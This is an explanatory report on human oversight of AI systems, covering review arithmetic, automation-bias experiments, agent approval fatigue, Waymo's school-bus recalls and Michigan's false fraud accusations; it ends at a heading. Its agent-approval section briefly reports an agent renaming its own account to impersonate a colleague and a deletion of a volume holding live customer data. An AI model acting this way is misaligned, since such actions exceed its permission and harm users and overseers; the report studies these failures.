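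Oversight happens at three or more levels, which mostly act at different speeds. In real-time oversight, for example, a radiologist corrects a report before anyone treats the patient. In systemic oversight, developers study results over days or weeks and retrain the model. In compliance oversight, officers enforce laws and contracts, for example by requiring retraining after patients report problems. Some failures are visible at only one level. An Amsterdam official reading one application at a time could not have noticed that Smart Check wrongly flagged women more often than men, because the pattern shows up only across hundreds of applications.

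Gaube and colleagues also describe three aims, from easiest to hardest. In *handover*, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Waymo's remote workers had roughly this job during the San Francisco blackout, and a backlog was enough to make them fail. *Error detection* means spotting a wrong output that looks like any other. *Synergy* requires people to override the wrong outputs and accept the right ones, so that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

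*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for an effective overseer. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise when to use it, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks) and the intention to do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues add that the organisation has to give the overseer enough time.

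Suppose a caseworker reviews the refusals that a benefits system proposes. If she sees only a score, she can't tell a wrong refusal from a right one. If she needs a manager's signature to change a decision, she will change few. If she has 30 seconds per case, she has no time to open a bank statement. If she has a target for closed cases, and agreeing takes one click while disagreeing takes a page of explanation, she has a reason to agree. Fixing three of these problems would achieve little if the fourth remained.

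### When review does more harm than good

Even an overseer who meets all these conditions makes mistakes. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 1 percent wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, catches 60 percent of the errors and overturns 2 percent of the correct decisions.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 100 | 40 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 0 | 198 |
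| Total wrong | 100 | 238 |

The reviewer lowers accuracy from about 99 percent to 97.6 percent. The reviewer corrects 60 percent of the system's 100 errors but wrongly overturns 2 percent of its 9,900 correct decisions, which adds more than three errors for each one removed.

This can still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of error may do very different amounts of harm. Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $h$ the share of errors that the reviewer catches and $f$ the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If an uncaught AI error costs $c_e$ and a wrong override costs $c_o$, review reduces the total harm when

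$$e\,h\,c_e > (1-e)\,f\,c_o$$

Here that means $60\,c_e > 198\,c_o$, so review is worthwhile only if an uncaught error is more than 3.3 times as bad as a wrong override. It easily is if the AI's errors leave families without rent money and a wrong override pays someone $50 too much. Review is also worthwhile if a wrong override does almost no harm, for example because the reviewer can only ask the claimant for another document. The reviewer's wages are an additional cost that this comparison leaves out.

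If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reviewer helps only when the AI is wrong more than about 3.2 percent of the time. If the AI got 10 percent of claims wrong, the same reviewer would remove 600 errors and add 180. An organisation that keeps its review process unchanged while its AI improves can therefore reach a point where review makes decisions worse, and nobody will notice unless someone counts the wrong overrides.

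Choosing which cases to review changes the result. Suppose the system's confidence scores are used to select 1,000 claims that contain 70 of the 100 errors. The same reviewer catches 42 of them and wrongly overturns about 19 correct decisions, so wrong decisions fall from 100 to 77. The reviewer also has ten times as long for each claim. If the extra time raises the share of errors caught to 80 percent and halves the rate of wrong overrides, the total falls to about 53.

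Selection leaves the other 9,000 claims unreviewed, and they contain 30 errors that the system made with high confidence. If the confidence scores become less reliable, that number will grow, but the reviewer's queue won't show the increase. Checking a small random sample of the unselected claims would reveal it.

### Two ways to misjudge a machine

The arithmetic uses fixed error rates for the reviewer, but those rates depend on what the AI has just recommended. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, or to overlook problems the machine has missed. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

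Automation bias can be very strong, even in experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

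*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a large study by the European Commission's research centre, found nearly the opposite. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train a "fair" AI adviser, which ignored gender and nationality, and a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. Then 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose one person to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of the original participants. Some professionals had no AI adviser. The researchers told the rest whether relying on theirs could lead them to discriminate.

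The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but followed neither very much. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This weak influence still changed who benefited. The professionals somewhat favoured women without AI, showed no preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the discriminatory AI.

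Bankers with the generic AI got back an average of 110 points on each loan of 100, about the same as bankers with no AI. They would have got back 120 by always following its advice, though this advantage is probably overstated because the researchers had trained the models on the same pool of applicants. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, attributes the results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. In later interviews, participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which is a problem when overseers are supposed to stop the employer's software from discriminating.

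People relied on the AI much more in an American hiring experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 online participants four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them set the level of bias.

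Participants picked white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI was biased, they copied its bias, and did so closely for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner.

| AI's bias | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
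| Moderate, against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to make people about 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes. But none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

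Differences in design may explain why the two experiments had different results. The European professionals had just written down what they wanted in an applicant, and the applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score. The Americans, who were not hiring professionals, chose among candidates whom the researchers had made equally good, so following the AI saved effort without making their choices worse. People may rely on a machine most when they have no strong reason to choose otherwise, and a biased system does much of its harm in those close cases.

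No single recommendation in the American experiment was visibly wrong either, since every candidate the AI recommended was qualified. A more attentive reviewer would not have solved this, because someone had to add up the recommendations over many jobs, which is work for the systemic level.

### Does training help?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

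In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, and the public 9.0 percent. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the AI as extensively tested, but this description made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs.

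Training may explain this result, since West Point teaches its cadets about AI and its limits. But the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this, because five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

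Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure is hard to interpret because it covers everyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right. Judging by the number of rounds, this seems to include people whose first answer was already correct.

Training also has to counter the overreliance that reliable systems encourage. Kahn and colleagues quote a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. People overseeing a reliable system get little practice at finding errors and have little reason to keep looking for them.

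### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better ($g = -0.23$).

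The results behind the average differ by whether people or the AI were better at the task, as the review arithmetic would predict. The combination beat both people alone and the AI alone where people were better ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was 73 percent accurate, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Working with the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but always accepting its answer would have raised it by 18.

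*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers tested the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers. Since the analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, many of the models in it are probably weaker than current ones, and a stronger AI leaves less room for a person to improve on it.

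Most of these experiments measured average performance, but a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be well worth having if they prevent one death. Still, the results mean that an organisation can't assume its reviewers improve decisions overall. It has to specify which harms the reviewers are there to prevent, and check that they do.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but the best-known success of human review with AI was organised this way.

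### Swedish mammograms

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or a new one. In the new procedure, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, an AI scored the images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

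AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports the trial's earlier results, in which the new procedure found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading work and no increase in false positives. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore waited to count *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

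*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), which published the trial's final results in January, reports 12 percent fewer interval cancers among women in the AI group. The trial mainly tested whether the new procedure was worse than the old one by more than a set margin, and it was not. That result supports a weaker claim than the 12 percent reduction in the headlines, which could partly be chance. According to epocrates's summary, the new procedure was also significantly more sensitive, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

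The procedure avoids several of the problems described so far. The radiologists are experts who read images every day, so they keep the skill they need to disagree with the AI. A radiologist looks at every image, so a low score from the AI can only remove the second reader. The AI also directs extra human attention to the cases most likely to need it, as in the example of the 1,000 selected claims.

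The trial is limited as evidence for oversight in general. It compared radiologists with and without AI but had no group in which the AI read images alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. AJMC notes that it took place in one country, covered one round of screening and might have turned out differently with less experienced radiologists. The Swedish result also depends on the AI having been good throughout the trial. Dratsch's experiment shows what could go wrong if the AI's marks became unreliable, so somebody has to keep checking its performance.

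### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent that writes code or handles email may ask its user's permission before each risky step. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading such requests after approving many harmless ones. Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day, and one in 1,000 is for a step that would do serious damage. Reading each request for 20 seconds takes over an hour a day. A developer who approves them all unread saves that hour and is right 99.9 percent of the time, but approves a seriously damaging step about once a week.

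Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that used their judgement, such as working out where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline grades. The researchers recorded how people felt about these approaches but did not measure how many errors each one caught.

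Human approval can be more useful when an agent asks for it less often. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to get an address from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding him in the directory, sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only renaming the account and sending the message changed anything outside the agent. Someone who had to approve all 98 actions would probably have been clicking without reading by the end, while someone asked to approve only those two would have had a good chance of questioning the renaming.

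A request for human approval also has to show what the action will do. A prompt asking PocketOS's founder to approve the deletion of a storage volume would have helped only if it had shown that the volume held live customer data. Noticing a problem doesn't help if nobody fixes it. In 31 percent of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

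How much review an agent needs depends on how reliable its work has to be. Let $e$ be the agent's error rate and $t$ the highest rate the organisation will accept. If a share $s$ of the errors reaches a reviewer, who catches a share $h$ of those, the remaining error rate is $e(1-sh)$. The organisation meets its target when

$$s\,h \ge 1 - \frac{t}{e}$$

For an agent that gets 5 percent of tasks wrong, the share of errors that must reach the reviewer is as follows.

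| Reviewer catches | To get errors down to 2.5% | To get errors down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | Impossible |
| 80% | 63% | 100% |
| 90% | 56% | 89% |

If the organisation picks tasks for review at random, these are also the shares of all tasks that someone has to check. Reducing errors to 1 percent would then take a very good reviewer who checks nearly everything, which may cancel the savings from using the agent. If the organisation can instead select 20 percent of the tasks that contain 90 percent of the errors, the same reviewer needs to check only those tasks. If the reviewer catches only 60 percent of errors, even checking every task is not enough, and the organisation needs a better agent, a second independent reviewer or an automatic test.

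Under the rule of three, an auditor can show that the organisation has met a 1 percent error target by checking 300 tasks and finding no errors, but only if the auditor would notice every error. An auditor who notices 60 percent of errors would need to check about 500 tasks without finding one.

### Who takes the blame?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what human oversight policies ask of them. He also argued that these policies legitimise bad systems, because an agency that can point to a human reviewer no longer has to show that its software is fit to use. If he is right, having a reviewer who catches few failures can be worse than having no reviewer.

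When an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it can take the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The caseworker with 30 seconds per case would sign 960 decisions in an eight-hour day. If 1 percent are wrong and she catches 60 percent of those, she approves about four wrong decisions a day, and her approval will be on file if one of them seriously harms a family.

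The experiments mostly support Green's first point, at least for people who review advice one case at a time. The Swedish trial shows that his conclusion doesn't hold everywhere, but its radiologists were doing a job they already knew. Overseers of a new system often have a job that nobody has done before. Gaube and colleagues share Elish's worry and warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but they think oversight can work if organisations design it properly.

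One reply to both critics is to test the overseers as carefully as the AI. An organisation can plant known errors in a reviewer's ordinary queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the test. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. The organisation can also have a second person re-examine a sample of overrides to find out how many were wrong, and compare the results between groups of claimants. Green himself made a similar proposal, arguing that agencies should have to produce evidence that their oversight works before they use a system.

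Another response is to improve the overseer's job. Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, understand how the AI reached its results, contribute something that mattered and talk to other overseers. Providing each of these costs little compared with a failed system. An employer could also limit how many cases one person reviews in a day and stop rewarding speed.

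The most ambitious reply is to move part of the responsibility from the individual reviewer to the organisation. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that organisations should shift from relying on individual overseers to an integrated system, with rules on when to override, records of the reasons and regular checks of the final decisions for bias. These checks would have detected the copied racial bias in the American experiment, which no single reviewer could see. They would also make it harder to blame the caseworker, because her managers would have figures on how many errors someone in her position can be expected to miss.

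Santoro goes further in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, arguing that late human intervention is too slow and inconsistent to rely on in a crisis. If police officers can tell a suspicious van from an ordinary one by how it moves, he says, designers should build those cues into the model instead of leaving them to people under pressure. He also wants the people who make design decisions to be held accountable for them, which would answer Elish's concern. His argument is strongest for failures that designers can foresee. Amsterdam's designers did foresee bias, but their correction failed, and the city found out only because people were checking the pilot's results.

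Higher levels of oversight can fail in the same ways as individual reviewers. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the checking to the other. They recommended clearer roles and accountability for both.

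## How is a failure noticed, stopped and put right?

After overseers spot a fault, someone still has to work out what went wrong, stop it, repair it, show that the repair worked and compensate the people the fault hurt.

| Stage | What has to happen | What makes it slow |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | Somebody records a sign of trouble | Outcomes arrive late, or nobody collects them |
| Recognition | Someone connects separate events to one cause | Each event looks like a one-off |
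| Stop | Someone with authority limits the system or switches it off | Stopping is expensive, and people disagree about the risk |
| Repair | Engineers find the cause and remove it | There may be several causes |
| Proof | New evidence shows that the failure has gone | Rare failures take a long time to rule out |
| Redress | Victims get back what they lost | Someone has to find them, and courts are slow |

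Delay in the first three stages usually adds victims, while delay in redress makes things worse for people already harmed.

### Why the first signal comes late

Monitoring for drift works best when the right answer soon becomes known. A hospital can check a sepsis model's predictions within days, but a bank may wait two years to learn whether a borrower repays. Meanwhile, it can at least check whether its applicants still resemble the people in the training data. Banks often use the *population stability index*:

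$$PSI = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of cases in category $i$ when the bank built the model, and $a_i$ is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little has changed, and the bank should act if the value is above 0.25.

Suppose self-employed people made 10 percent of claims when a benefits agency built its model and now make 20 percent. The population stability index, which measures how much the inputs have changed, is about 0.08, too low to set off an alarm. But if the model gets 30 percent of self-employed claims wrong and 5 percent of the others, its overall error rate has risen from 7.5 to 10 percent. The size of a change in the inputs is a poor guide to how much it matters. The index also misses changes in the right answer, for example when the applicants stay the same but a new law makes more of them eligible.

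Some outcomes can't be observed, such as how well rejected job applicants would have done. A manager who adjusts hiring software after each bad hire will therefore keep making it stricter. The employer can estimate how many good applicants the software turns away by interviewing a random sample of those rejected. If the employer would have hired 4 of the 20 people interviewed, about a fifth of all rejected applicants are probably good enough, though with so few interviews the true share could be anywhere from 6 to 44 percent.

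### What complaints and appeals reveal

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. A dashboard shows the errors that its designers defined, while a claimant can explain that the form has no box for irregular pay. However, the number of successful appeals greatly understates the number of errors. If an agency overturns 40 refusals a month, but only one in ten wrongly refused people appeals and 80 percent of those win, the agency is wrongly refusing about

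$$\frac{40}{0.1 \times 0.8} = 500$$

people a month. The people who don't appeal are often those who cannot understand the letter or have no time to fight it. A fall in complaints may mean that the system has improved or that people have given up.

An appeal may correct one case but leave the fault in place, as happened for years under Robodebt. Whenever an agency overturns a decision, it should search its records for other cases with the same features.

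### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended to let children on or off. In mid-September 2025, Waymo put new driving software on most of its cars, which already had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new software changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo gave this explanation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). As at Knight Capital, a change elsewhere in the software made an old function dangerous.

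| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known case |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| January 12, 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin, Texas, after a remote worker's wrong answer |
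| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a new investigation covering 2,895 vehicles |

The first signal came quickly, but Waymo's engineers identified the fault only in October, while studying a rise in such events. Outsiders were noticing too. NHTSA's file on its first investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as what prompted it. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses.

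Waymo kept the cars running while it worked on the fix. The district asked it to suspend service for four hours each morning and four each afternoon, when the buses are busiest, but a district official told FOX 7 Austin that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. One reason to keep the cars running is that riders who can't get a driverless taxi may travel with a human driver, who is more likely to crash. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in the district. Comparing them with Waymo's cars requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met, and NHTSA asked Waymo for its number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

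### Did the fix work?

In a letter, the Austin school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo's November 5 letter about the software updates. Electrek reports that the district concluded the updates were "clearly not working as intended", but it was too early to tell because the fix was still being rolled out to cars until November 17. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last of them on November 14.

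Later incidents are harder to excuse. By late January the district had counted 23 incidents, Education Week (2026) reports. The National Transportation Safety Board describes one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12 an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus picking up pupils and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

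The November fix made cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. That could not help a car whose remote worker had just said the bus's signals were not active. Even if the software repair was perfect, cars could still pass buses, because the failure had more than one cause. The incident that prompted NHTSA's first investigation also looked different, because that car came out of a side street and turned across the front of the bus, close to children getting off.

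NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not published the total, as the website Bot Mutiny (2026) notes. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards was probably much longer, so most incidents could have come later even if the rate had fallen a lot. But a complete repair would have left hardly any. The new investigation will examine whether the fix was adequate and has not yet reached a finding.

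St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and the first event Waymo found had not led to a citation either.

It can take many weeks of driving to show that a repair like this worked. Austin had been recording about 1.5 violations a week. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of two school weeks in a row without a violation would have been about 5 percent, so two clean weeks would suggest some improvement. By the rule of three, showing that the rate had fallen by 90 percent, to 0.15 a week, would take $3/0.15 = 20$ clean school weeks. Waymo filed its recall 23 days after the last car received the repair, and listed the repair as complete. A company can get evidence faster by driving test cars past a parked school bus hundreds of times,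 from every angle seen in the real incidents, with remote workers handling the cars' requests for help as usual.

### Limiting use until the repair is ready

Waymo acted faster in April 2026, when an empty car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. The same day, the company restricted driving at times and places where fast roads might flood, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This reduced the cars' exposure to floodwater while Waymo worked on a permanent fix, which was still in development when it filed the recall in May.

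Restricting where an AI system operates helps only until the company lifts the restriction, so the company still has to fix the fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures, but then on May 18 seven cars entered a construction zone near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on June 25.

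*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on November 6, and that three days later three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these eleven incidents. It has since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and taken them off freeways nationwide while it looks for a remedy.

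California's motor vehicle department had by then barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back. In the school-bus recall, the cars kept driving and the regulator had to find out afterwards whether the repair had worked. Making the company prove its repair first means a longer wait for riders, but it seems right after two failed repairs.

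### Michigan's false fraud accusations

The burden of proof matters even more when a system accuses people. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. It decided 22,427 of them with no human involvement.

A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When records didn't match, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. If none came, it recorded fraud. The state could then take the disputed amount, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, from wages and tax refunds.

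Consider a person whom the system wrongly accused of receiving $1,500 too much. The bill came to $1,500 plus a $6,000 penalty, or $7,500 before interest. Had the agency needed to prove fraud before collecting, an unread message would have cost this person nothing. If a share $r$ of wrongly accused people managed to clear themselves in time and $D$ was the disputed amount, the average loss was

$$(1-r) \times 5D$$

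With $r$ at 30 percent, that is $5,250 each. Treating silence as guilt turned a mismatch in the records into a large debt. Even people who replied had to prove they had not lied, perhaps with payroll records from an employer that had closed.

Lawyers and workers' groups who saw many of these cases recognised the pattern and sued in 2015. The state stopped the automatic decisions that year and began to review them. It found that 93 percent of those it checked were wrong, affecting more than 20,000 people. It then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The error rate was lower in cases involving staff, though the two groups of cases may have differed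 in other ways. Nearly half of the decisions involving staff were still wrong, so their involvement was a poor safeguard.

In August 2017 the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Compensation for the rest of the harm took much longer. The state fought the case until Michigan's supreme court ruled against it in 2022, then settled that October for $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after the first accusations. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of recipients at about 3,000, which works out at roughly $6,700 each before legal fees.

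The agency had first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Many of them got nothing from the settlement because it covered only people from whom the state had first taken money after a cut-off date (Michigan Public, 2022). That date was in March 2015, six months before the lawsuit, because Michigan allows people only six months to give notice of such a claim. The rule excluded the earliest victims, who had little chance of knowing that a computer had made the same mistake about thousands of others.

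The agency could have avoided much of this by suspending collection whenever someone disputed a debt. Once it knew about the fault, it could also have used its records to find and pay everyone affected, without waiting for them to sue.

### Failures the public record misses

Regulators' records give a partial view of how often AI fails after approval. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. It links 60 of them to 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that better testing beforehand would have caught some of the faults.

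The 6 percent recall rate doesn't measure how often devices fail, because a manufacturer recalls a device only after somebody has noticed a problem, and the newest devices had been on sale for just a few months. A scanner that misses an extra one in every 50 tumours may never be recalled, because each miss looks like ordinary bad luck. Few of the recalled devices had gone through a clinical trial, but the same is true of AI devices in general, so this alone doesn't show that devices without a trial fail more often.

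Outside medicine, researchers rely mostly on public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors build largely from news stories. The OECD's AI incidents monitor also draws on the news. A team doing a hazard analysis should search these collections to learn what can go wrong, but they don't reliably show how often it does. Journalists write more about famous companies and visible accidents than about a landlord's screening software, and editors find English-language stories more easily. The number of entries can rise because AI is causing more harm, because more people use it or because reporters have become more interested. Entries also differ in scale, and a single one may cover anything from harm to one person to hundreds of thousands of false debts.

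Mandatory reports avoid some of this bias, but they contain only what the rules define as an incident. American companies must report certain crashes of driverless cars to NHTSA. Those reports would have missed a car that passed a school bus without hitting anyone, but the bus cameras provided evidence of it.

### Who pays for the failure?

Without liability, the person hurt by a failure bears its cost. Liability law can move that cost to the company that used the system or the one that built it, and contracts between the two often move it again. Whoever ends up paying then has a reason to prevent failures. In principle, a company will spend up to $p \times L$ to prevent a failure that has probability $p$ and would cost it $L$. If only one victim in ten gets compensation, $L$ is a tenth of the real harm and the company will spend too little.

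The EU's new product liability directive will make some claims easier for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the victim. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. It may therefore help someone injured by a driverless car, but a person wrongly refused a loan by a model would need a different law.

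Insurance spreads the cost of harm among many customers, but insurers have become wary of covering AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for several kinds of business policy, including those that cover directors and professional mistakes. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. An exclusion leaves the cost with the business that bought the policy or, if that business can't pay, with the victim.

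Common-cause failure gives insurers a good reason to worry. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $100,000 to an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and will rarely pay more than $13 million. If all the firms use the same model and a single fault affects them all, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $1 billion.

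Other insurers have started to cover AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests AI agents against its own safety standard and insures those that pass. Such policies could improve safety if careful firms pay lower premiums, as firms with sprinklers do for fire insurance. But insurers set prices from past losses, which may be a poor guide to future risk because AI systems change so fast. Insurance can also weaken a customer's incentive to be careful, unless the customer still bears part of each loss.

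Some harms remain even after full compensation. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, acknowledged in *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* that the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced". For example, a bankruptcy can still make it harder to rent a home or borrow money years after the refund arrives. It is worth spending more to prevent such harms than compensation is expected to cost, because compensation leaves out much of what people lose.

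## When is a system good enough to use, and what does the law require?

Before a hospital switches on a sepsis alert, someone has to weigh how many cases it catches, how badly it could fail and what staff will do when it goes down, and decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. In several dangerous industries, engineers do this by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

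### A safety case for a hospital alert

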